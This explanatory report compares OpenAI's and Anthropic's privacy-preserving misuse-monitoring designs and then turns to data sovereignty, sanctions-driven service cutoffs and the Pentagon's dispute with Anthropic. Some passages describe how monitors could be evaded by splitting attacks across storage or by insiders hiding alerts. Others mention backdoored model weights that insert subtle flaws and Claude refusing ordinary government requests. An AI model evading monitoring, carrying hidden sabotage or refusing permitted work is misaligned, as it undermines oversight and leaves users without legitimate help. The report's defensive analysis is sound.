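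Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later on 5.2. The arrangement covers only their internal business applications. The bank's fraud tool would qualify, but an app that answers account holders might not. Anthropic can change or withdraw it.

The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore too strong. In early December 2026, Anthropic's instructions still required 30-day retention for these models unless the company had expressly authorised an exception.

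Some customers were still worried after the two announcements. In mid-September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report by The Information that large companies were limiting which models their staff could use and for what. Many feared that vendors would train models on their intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they don't train on enterprise data by default. But both collect metadata (information about use, not the prompts themselves), which moving the logs to the customer's storage does not prevent, and Tom's Hardware found little public detail on what the metadata contains.

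### Two designs compared

Both systems use software to search stored conversations for patterns and leave the investigation to the customer. The table shows OpenAI's design as of its August preview and Anthropic's as of its public beta, which opened to eligible customers on 23 November.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | On the customer's infrastructure or, in a version still in development, on OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
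| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses this |
| Where detection runs | In OpenAI's automated systems, at an undisclosed location | In the cloud company's environment for Bedrock and Google Cloud; otherwise in Anthropic's automated systems, at an undisclosed location |
| What the vendor learns | Category and severity of each alert, and anything the customer shares | The customer's report on a flag, and possibly more |
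| Who reviews a flag | Customer | Customer |
| Who can suspend service | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Not stated | Customer pays the cloud company for storage and data transfer; Anthropic charges nothing |

With OpenAI's system, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives a short label, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI says its staff never see the content, even after a flag. A customer that wants to appeal can send OpenAI the relevant transcripts.

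Anthropic's system produces a "Safety Case" when it detects a pattern. The customer's security team can collect the case from its own storage or feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own logs. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the team then reports back to Anthropic.

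Anthropic emphasises that flags go directly to the customer, but it also receives the customer's report and collects some metadata. Under the interim arrangement, its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and Anthropic has announced no plan to exempt customers of the new system. It is unclear from its September announcement and Pogorelec's account of the beta whether Anthropic automatically gets a copy of each Safety Case, or even a label like OpenAI's. This matters because a vendor cannot suspend anyone over a flag it doesn't know about.

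Anthropic's system offers storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so customers also have to check which ones they have turned on. A bank that enabled only the first would have its logs in its own cloud account but no guarantee that no one at Anthropic reviews them.

On Azure and Bedrock, content kept for monitoring could already stay in the cloud company's storage. The new designs let the customer hold this content, and they also include searches across conversations.

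Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, and Help Net Security points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already employs people who investigate security alerts at night, but a law firm with fifty employees may have nobody who can tell a real attack from a false alarm.

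The term "zero data retention" also covers less than it used to. The Stack reported that Anthropic's design requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, even if Anthropic keeps no copy. A bank that once arranged for nobody to keep its prompts now has a month of them in its own storage, where an intruder could find them.

Separate storage may also weaken detection. If a thief uses keys stolen from three banks to run ten sessions at each, a vendor that holds all the logs can connect the thirty sessions, but a monitor that searches each bank's storage separately would find only ten at a time. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data never leave the cloud company, so an attack divided between them would be even harder to connect. A vendor could compare small signals from different customers without comparing their text, but neither company's announcement explains whether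 its system does so.

### What customer-managed keys can and cannot prevent

With customer-managed keys, a vendor can still read the customer's data if the customer permits it. In a typical arrangement, the storage service encrypts each log, and the key stays in a key-management service that the bank controls. When the vendor's monitoring software needs to read a log, it sends a decryption request to the key service, which checks whether the bank has given the software permission and records the request. If the bank withdraws permission, the software can no longer read the stored logs.

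This protects the logs well against someone who copies the encrypted files and against a storage administrator who has no permission to use the key, since neither can read them. A vendor employee cannot browse last month's conversations unnoticed. The bank also gets a record of each time the monitor opened the bank's logs, and can ask questions if the monitor opened far more than usual.

But the monitor has to read the text to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. While the monitor is running, the text is readable in its machine's memory. Anyone who controls that machine or the monitor's code could, in principle, copy the text or change the program so that the "limited" signal it sends to the vendor includes a customer's name. The key service would record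 a permitted request whether or not this happened. The model also processed the prompt in readable form before there was any log to encrypt.

So it matters who runs the monitor and where. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described it as "automated systems we provide to you", which could mean software inside the bank's own account or a service on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic warns customers that their cloud company may charge them for data egress, which is data leaving the storage service's network or region. This suggests that in at least some set-ups the monitor reads the logs from outside that network or region.

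Remote attestation could reduce the trust this requires, because the bank could verify which program was requesting the key before releasing it. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, recommends this kind of technology in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, arguing that it gives stronger guarantees than policy alone but listing appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the vendor will want to change its monitor whenever attackers change their methods, and each new version has a new fingerprint. If the bank inspected every version, it would delay the improvements. If it accepted whatever the vendor signed, it would again have to trust the vendor, though it would have a record of what ran.

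A customer that can revoke the encryption key for the logs can also stop the misuse monitor from reading them. The vendor therefore needs a rule for when this happens, and the safest is that the model stops answering until the monitor can read the logs again. Managing its own keys also doesn't give a customer zero retention. On Anthropic's own platform, a workspace that uses customer-managed keys cannot turn retention off.

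Encryption also doesn't settle who can demand the logs in court. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased themselves. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Whether a party suing the vendor could obtain logs from a customer's storage is a question that neither company had addressed by early September. (Laws that let foreign governments demand data raise a separate problem.)

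### What outsiders can verify

Customers currently have to take much of this on trust. As of early September, neither vendor had published its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe or an independent audit of its design. Anthropic had also not disclosed the length of its rolling window of traffic, according to Help Net Security. The company had argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" but had not claimed that detection needs exactly 30 days.

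OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did either on schedule. According to The Next Web, the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, a data software company. Large customers like these can ask for technical details under a confidentiality agreement, while a smaller firm may have to decide from the announcement. Gogia thinks verification is the hard part and the architecture is entirely feasible, since security products have worked with derived signals for a generation.

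*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* favors the simpler privacy policies of many large cloud companies, which it assumes will look at customer data only under a warrant or similar legal process. That assumption is too generous for AI services, since Bedrock uses automated abuse detection. The article's underlying complaint is still fair, because a vendor can change its definition of unsafe activity on its own, whereas court orders follow public rules. The article also discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

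With the vendor's permission, the bank's security staff could test the monitor themselves by spreading a mock attack over three weeks and several accounts and checking whether an alert arrives. They should also run some harmless but odd-looking work, such as a batch of questions from the fraud team, to estimate how often the monitor raises false alarms. These tests would measure only detection. To learn whether the monitor leaks text, somebody would have to examine its code and the machines it runs on.

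### When the wrongdoer receives the alert

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a stolen key, the bank can phone the engineer, cancel the key within minutes and find out what else the thief touched, all faster than any vendor could. Alerting the customer also works well when an AI agent starts attacking other systems on its own, since nobody at the bank wants that and the bank can shut the agent down.

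A dishonest employee is a harder problem. The security team can investigate someone in marketing who is using the model to write malware, but a culprit who works in the security team would see the alert and could stop or hide the evidence. The culprit could also close the case as a false alarm and send Anthropic a reassuring report, and an accomplice who administers the storage could delete the conversations. Because the Safety Case contains no prompts, nobody at Anthropic could compare the report with what the employee had asked.

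OpenAI's design has an advantage here because the employee cannot completely hide an alert. Its category and severity reach OpenAI whatever the employee does. But OpenAI then has to decide how to respond based on only that label. A serious cybersecurity alert might come from an attack on a hospital or an authorised test of the bank's own login page. If OpenAI asks for the transcripts, the person who selects them may be the culprit. If it suspends the whole account, it also shuts down the bank's refund agent.

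The bank can make a cover-up harder by sending each alert to two people in different departments, at least one of whom cannot administer the AI system. It can also keep the logs in storage where nobody, including administrators, can alter or delete them until the 30 days are over.

The vendor could keep a hash (a short fingerprint) of each conversation when it transfers the text to the bank. It should mix in a random value that it stores with the log, so that nobody can identify a short prompt by hashing likely guesses. If the bank later produced the conversation, the vendor could check that nobody had edited it, and could easily tell if a conversation was missing. Neither company's announcement mentions hashes.

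None of the bank's precautions works if the organisation itself is the wrongdoer, because the reviewers and the storage administrator all answer to the same management. A criminal group's front company might respond to an alert by carrying on more carefully. Anthropic's June rule handled this case better than either of the newer designs, because a reviewer who did not work for the customer could read the flagged text.

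The vendors reduce this risk by offering the designs only to eligible customers. A large bank is supervised by regulators, has a reputation to protect, and is unlikely to be a front for anyone. Still, a company can pass an eligibility check and later be taken over by a dishonest owner. A single mistake would be worst with the capabilities that worry vendors most, such as help with biological weapons.

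For those areas, the vendor should directly receive at least the category, severity and account identity, and be able to act without the customer's agreement. A label is weak evidence for cutting off an entire bank, but it is enough to suspend one access key for a few hours while someone outside the department concerned reads the transcript. If the customer refuses this review, the vendor has a better reason to suspend the customer's other keys.

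## Data sovereignty and the vendor's power to withdraw service

*Data sovereignty* is control over which state's law, and which organisation, can reach one's data and systems. Suppose the bank opens a subsidiary in Frankfurt and rents its AI model from an American cloud company, which promises to keep every prompt and log in a German data centre. Keeping the data in Germany settles only one of the four questions that data sovereignty involves, though the bank's directors may conclude that it gives Germany control of the data.

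| Question | Does the Frankfurt data centre settle it? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the host store the data? | Yes | Whether the bank uses only services that run there |
| Whose law can compel disclosure? | No, although German law certainly applies | Where the companies that control the data are based or do business |
| Who can read the data? | No | Who holds the encryption keys, and who runs the machine that processes the prompts |
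| Who can stop the service? | No | Who operates the service, who licenses the model, and which governments can give those companies orders |

Customers even need to check where each service is hosted. Hugh Milward, Microsoft's vice-president of corporate affairs in the UK, told Parliament's Business and Trade Committee in February 2026 that Azure gave access to around 10,000 AI services, about 1,800 of them from within the UK (transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). British customers use the rest from data centres abroad. Milward also said that keeping data in the UK does not make them safer, because Microsoft applies the same security everywhere. This is a fair point about protection from hackers, but it doesn't address the committee's question, which was about governments.

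### When two countries' laws conflict

In 2013, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which the company stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled it in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Under the Act, authorities with a warrant or similar order can require a provider within US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the provider stores it. The Act can also apply to a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, so it may cover a German cloud company with a New York office.

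EU data-protection law restricts this kind of transfer. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order is not by itself enough to justify handing over personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Other legal grounds for a transfer exist, but they are narrow.

If a US prosecutor demands prompts stored in Frankfurt, the cloud company risks a contempt penalty if it refuses and an EU fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies without a valid ground. The prosecutor could avoid the conflict by asking the German authorities to obtain the data, but this takes longer. The company could also ask the US judge to cancel the order. The CLOUD Act gives it a specific right to do so only if compliance would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act.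 The UK has had one since 2022, and the EU opened negotiations in 2019. Without an agreement, the company depends on the judge's willingness to consider foreign law.

A report by the French Sénat names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 as two more sources of risk. The act lets US authorities secretly compel a provider to help them. The executive order governs intelligence gathering and does not by itself oblige a company to hand over anything, so the report seems to overstate the order's reach by listing it as a power to compel.

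In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified to the Sénat about data from French schools and town halls. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that he could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass the data to the US government without French consent, but he added that this had never happened.

S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* treats encryption and control of the keys as crucial because a company can hand over only what it can read. If the bank holds the keys to its stored logs, a warrant served on the storage company produces only unreadable files. As with misuse monitoring, though, the keys protect stored logs and not the prompts the model is processing.

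### Territory, cloud provider and chip maker

Governments have the same difficulty working out how much AI computing they control. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels: how much computing capacity is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies make the chips. It applies these levels to nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a few regions and a handful of providers have most of the capacity, and nearly all of it runs on one manufacturer's chips.

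The Frankfurt subsidiary's computing is located in Germany, but the provider and the chip maker are American. The provider's nationality matters most for data disclosure and withdrawal of service, because the provider runs the service every day. A chip maker normally has no ongoing access to chips it has sold, though its government can block future deliveries through export licensing.

The three levels leave out the company that developed the model. If the bank moved to a German cloud company but licensed an American vendor's model to run there, the vendor could still end the licence or stop sending updates.

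### EU rules in force and proposed

No general EU rule stops the Frankfurt subsidiary from using an American host. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to specify where the supplier stores and processes data, and requires an exit plan for critical functions. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to let customers switch to a competitor. It also requires them to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data where such access would conflict with EU law.

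On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a stricter scheme, the Cloud and AI Development Act. It was still a proposal on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and make public bodies assess the risks before they buy. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that each level requires a different degree of European ownership and localisation, and that the aim is to restrict non-EU providers' handling of sensitive work.

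Critics disagree about whether the proposal would achieve this. *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (Tech Times, 2026) argues that the CLOUD Act prevents any US provider from legally meeting the standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, calls the proposal discriminatory in its statement *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026).

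Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the proposed act to preserve the status quo. They object to the legal threshold of contributing to "the preservation of public order", which they think would effectively exclude public-sector activities from parts of the scheme. Both predictions could come true, since a strict standard changes little if few purchases have to meet it. The assurance levels are for public purchasers, so a private bank would feel the effects mainly through the market.

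### The prosecutor's email account

None of these rules would necessarily keep a service running. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). According to JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan could no longer use his Microsoft email account and had moved to a Swiss provider.

It is still unclear who disconnected Khan. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft thus denied cutting off the court, but did not say who had cut off the prosecutor. Milward told the British committee that the court had decided to disconnect him. When an MP suggested that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward replied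 "We did", then added that the court can switch its own users on and off. His testimony later prompted a request for correction, so it cannot settle the question.

Khan would have lost the account either way. If the court disconnected him, it was responding to a sanction that bound its American supplier, and the server's location would not have mattered. Heise's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* reports that the court has since decided to replace its Microsoft software with openDesk, developed by a company the German government owns. The court may need the replacement, because the United States also sanctioned its president and a senior trial lawyer in August 2026, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026).

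### The refinery that sued

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian company with about 8% of the country's refining capacity, because the EU had sanctioned it. The EU did so primarily because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, according to WorldECR (2025). Neither India nor the United States had ordered the suspension, so a customer that checks only its vendor's home government would miss this risk.

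The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara complained it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences in full. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and asked the Delhi High Court to order the service restored. The court issued notice on 28 July. Microsoft restored email, Teams and other services on 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025).

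The court closed the case and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara described this as a ruling in its favour, but the court did not have to decide whether the suspension was lawful. The case mainly shows that a lawsuit in the customer's own country can work quickly against a vendor that wants to keep doing business there. Even so, a bank whose agents stopped for two days would have a serious backlog.

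### How Microsoft investigated data it had not read

Microsoft's third case involved its own terms of service. In May 2025, after reports that the Israeli military was using its technology in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said that two reviews had found no breach of those terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

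On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled specific storage and AI services.

*Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) explains how the company reached this decision without opening the customer's files. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Information in these records about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands supported parts of the Guardian's account. A cloud company needs records like these to bill customers, so a customer cannot encrypt them or opt out of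 them.

Billing records show how much a customer stores and which services it buys, but not whether the stored data is recorded phone calls or satellite pictures. The Guardian's sources supplied that information. Microsoft's president, Smith, acknowledged that some of them had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft had always been able to enforce its rule, but its earlier reviews had found no breach. Strict privacy does not necessarily protect customers from withdrawal of service, since a vendor may act on a newspaper report and billing records.

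Privacy also limited what the investigation could establish. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that nobody at Microsoft or Covington examined the contents, so exactly what the unit stored remains unknown. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company did give the ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms.

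The withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance, since Microsoft could not make its competitors apply the same rule. The Decoder relays reports that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Amazon and Google had committed to build data centres in Israel under the government's Nimbus programme, specifically to keep such data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

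### Can a vendor enforce only its safety rules?

These cases support an argument against vendor-side enforcement. A vendor's rule can bind an unwilling customer only if the vendor can refuse or stop service without the customer's consent. A vendor that can disable a subscription over mass surveillance can also disable one over a sanctions order, or because it has changed its mind about a market. A customer that accepts this power for the sake of safety therefore also accepts its use for purposes the customer might reject, including those of future governments. The US defence department has a similar fear about Anthropic.

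Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft would soon have no business left if it willingly cut customers off. This commercial incentive gives customers some protection against a vendor's whims, but much less against government orders, as the MP Charlie Maynard objected, because the US government can put more pressure on Microsoft than any customer can.

The argument is also weaker for some controls. A permission check run at the bank gives the vendor no power over the bank. A filter against questions about nerve agents needs to block only those questions. A sealed on-premises model need not give the vendor a way to shut it off, if the vendor releases the decryption key once, at installation, and accepts that the filter will go out of date.

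Monitoring is much harder to separate from the power to withdraw service, because the vendor has to be able to act on what it detects to protect outsiders from a dishonest customer. The contract can at least limit that action, for example by requiring the vendor to suspend one access key before suspending the whole account.

### Notice, escrow and replacements

A *notice period* gives the customer time to move when a vendor changes its policy or retires a product. It may be useless if sanctions require the vendor to stop service, because a contract cannot oblige the vendor to break the law. A long notice period can be dangerous, since a vendor that catches a customer preparing an attack should not have to wait 90 days to cut off access. A contract could sensibly let the vendor immediately suspend the users or keys involved in suspected misuse, and require notice in all other cases where the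 law allows it.

Microsoft has also promised to defend its government customers in US courts. Such a promise is useful, but a private bank would have to negotiate its own, and a lawsuit does not keep the service running while the case is pending unless a judge orders it.

With *escrow*, a third party keeps a copy of the software and releases it if the vendor withdraws. Microsoft offered European governments a copy of its source code in a secure Swiss vault. Baauw, a Dutch critic, dismissed the offer as useless to customers, according to NL Times. Source code is of little help to an organisation that cannot build and run a cloud from it.

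Model weights would be more useful in escrow, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. But a bank that received them could fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. A vendor that keeps its weights private for safety reasons is unlikely to accept escrow terms that release them whenever its government imposes sanctions, and the same sanctions might forbid the release.

A *local operator* can keep a copy of the service running. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports that the German software company SAP agreed with Microsoft in November 2025 to keep Microsoft's services available to government clients of SAP's Delos Cloud in an emergency, including one caused by sanctions. Microsoft also sells Azure Local, which Milward said can run disconnected "over a period of time" for certain workloads. These limits matter because software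 without security updates becomes more dangerous every month. For an AI service, the bank should ask whether the weights are on the local operator's machines, because a local service that only passes prompts to the vendor's API will stop when the API does.

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. It found that these products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange dependence on foreign suppliers.

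The bank could instead use several suppliers. Brookings (2026) recommends this to countries as part of "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies layer by layer, diversify suppliers and insist on common standards that make switching easier. To protect against sanctions, the suppliers have to be in different jurisdictions, since one US order could stop two American vendors at once. The bank also has to test its agent on each model, because models differ in what they refuse and how they use tools.

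Easy switching between vendors protects an honest customer from a vendor that acts arbitrarily. It also weakens safety enforcement, because it equally helps a dishonest customer escape a justified suspension, as the Israeli unit apparently did.

### Open-weight models and the Chinese question

Running an open-weight model on its own server gives the bank the most complete protection against withdrawal. No outside company can turn the model off, and the developer has no prompts to disclose. Governments with authority over the bank could still demand its data, and courts could order it to stop using the model. The bank would also have to buy and maintain the machines and run every filter and monitor itself.

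Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. In April 2026, the chairs of two US House committees began investigating American companies that use them, and sent letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes concerns about national, economic and computer security, including the models' use in systems that can access sensitive information. According to a news story reposted on Slashdot, Cursor's Composer 2 model is built on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

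Executives such as Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase have publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to the same Slashdot story. An unnamed committee aide said the investigation also covered whether the United States has a good enough open-weight strategy of its own. Without one, the aide suggested, companies and cyber defenders may have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The mention of defenders suggests that "restricted" refers to safety filters. If so, strict vendor-side enforcement may be pushing some customers towards models on which vendors cannot enforce such controls.

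A downloaded Chinese model does rather well on the four questions about sovereignty. If the bank runs it on its own server in Germany and blocks outgoing connections, the data stay in Germany, nobody in China can read them, and Beijing cannot switch the model off. The bank would lose most of these advantages if it used the same model through a Chinese company's API, because Chinese law can compel Chinese companies to disclose data they store abroad.

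The remaining risk is in the model's weights. The developer chose what the model learned and what it refuses, and nobody can fully inspect billions of parameters for hidden behaviour. A coding model that occasionally wrote a subtle security flaw could harm the bank without contacting its developer. This could happen with a model from any country, so the bank should test every model it uses and limit what the model can do. The developer's nationality still matters because it determines which government could pressure the developer before release.

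The bank's customers and regulators could also make it give up the model. If Congress barred Chinese models from federal contract work, for example, a contractor might have to remove one that still worked. The contractor would then need a replacement, as Nayara did, although a law would probably allow more time to find one.

An American or European open-weight model would avoid that ban, though it might be less capable. The bank could also keep one as a reserve while using a more capable hosted model for daily work. It should then run its refund agent on the reserve for a day every few months, with the filters and monitoring it would use in a real emergency. These tests could show whether the bank relies on safety controls that it would lose if the vendor withdrew the hosted service.

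## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its contract with OpenAI

At the end of February 2026, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and gave OpenAI the contract. Both vendors had said that the military must not use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons. Anthropic had put these limits in its terms of use and had almost no technical means of enforcing them, while OpenAI insisted on running its own filters. The choice is surprising if the department feared interference by its vendor, because Anthropic had less technical ability to interfere.

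### What Anthropic could do after delivery

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitoring program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything.

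Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, much the same in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company said it had no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no kill switch after deployment, and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand. According to the California court, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision. A model in use does not change by itself, so to alter its behaviour Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

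The limits therefore depended on the terms of use and on which requests Claude's training led it to decline. By January 2026 the terms were fairly permissive. They allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms, so the training evidently did not guarantee either ban. If the Pentagon had violated either ban, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit.

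### What OpenAI can check and what it has to take on trust

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and amended on 2 March, lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI runs the filters and other safeguards, which it calls its "safety stack", and can update them at any time. OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the department, and the contract sets out the permitted uses. OpenAI says that this architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody violates the prohibitions.

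That seems too confident. Filters can only analyse the text and images that reach the model, and whether a use is prohibited often depends on other information.

| Prohibited use | What OpenAI's filters could plausibly detect | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Requests to select or attack a target | Whether a person approves the strike before it happens |
| Domestic surveillance | Bulk processing of names and addresses that look American | Who the people are, how the department got the data, and why it wants the answer |
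| High-stakes automated decisions | Requests to score or rank people | Whether an official reviews the score before acting on it |

OpenAI argues that a cloud model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need "edge" deployment, with the model on the device. This is true of a weapon that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, but a drone with a working link could send pictures to a cloud model and receive an order to fire. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes an autonomous strike as one in which the model identifies a target, determines that the criteria for attacking it are met, and launches the weapon. A model in a data centre could do all three.

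Domestic surveillance is even harder to detect, because an analyst who wants a summary of somebody's movements can send almost the same prompt whether that person lives in Ohio or abroad. The March amendment forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, but a prompt rarely shows what the analyst intends. OpenAI's cleared employees might be able to tell if they could read the prompts and question the analysts. OpenAI says these employees are "in the loop" but does not explain whether they may do either or can stop a job.

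The announcement also does not specify who administers the classified machines. If another company or the department administers them, OpenAI needs that party's cooperation to keep its filters in place.

Even so, OpenAI has much more control over its system than Anthropic had. It can correct a weak filter while the system is in use, and it may notice patterns that nobody outside the department would otherwise see. Ending the contract should also end the service, whereas a copy of Claude on someone else's machines would keep running.

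### The "all lawful purposes" standard

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Under such a clause, the law limits how the customer uses the system, and the vendor's policy does not, unless the contract says otherwise. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

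The contract's weapons clause follows the same approach. It forbids OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not prohibit the system from directing it independently. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. The published text cites a directive dated January 2023, but the sentence about human control gives no date, so lawyers could disagree about which version of the policy applies.

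The amended rule on surveillance is firmer and expressly prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the department has bought. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The Pentagon may use the system for any lawful purpose, but OpenAI retains "full discretion" over its safety stack. The published clauses do not establish whether the Pentagon's right or OpenAI's discretion prevails when a filter blocks a lawful request, or who decides whether a disputed use is lawful.

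Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, if the law lets an agency buy records about Americans that it would need a warrant to collect itself, a lawful-use clause would let the agency use a model to combine millions of those records into individual profiles. OpenAI's contract amendment is meant to close this gap, so the two companies' written limits on surveillance ended up closer than the public dispute suggested.

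### The government's case against Anthropic

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March.

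In the California case, the government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it lacked the access to do either. The government did not rebut that evidence, and by August it had backed away from the claim.

The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss. The government told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it, whatever the contract said. The California court replied that the Pentagon tests each model first, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would be insufficient. But, as Anderson warned, tests that find nothing do not prove a system secure. The same problem applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any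 other "black box" model, and OpenAI has more opportunities to alter what the Pentagon gets because it can change its filters at any time.

Refusals were another complaint. The D.C. Circuit found that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this, and the California court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. An unexpected refusal can still do damage in an emergency, whatever the vendor's motive.

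Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage terms. Allowing exceptions would have loosened those terms. But if Michael's account is right, requiring a call was a poor design, since a commander might need an exception in the middle of the night.

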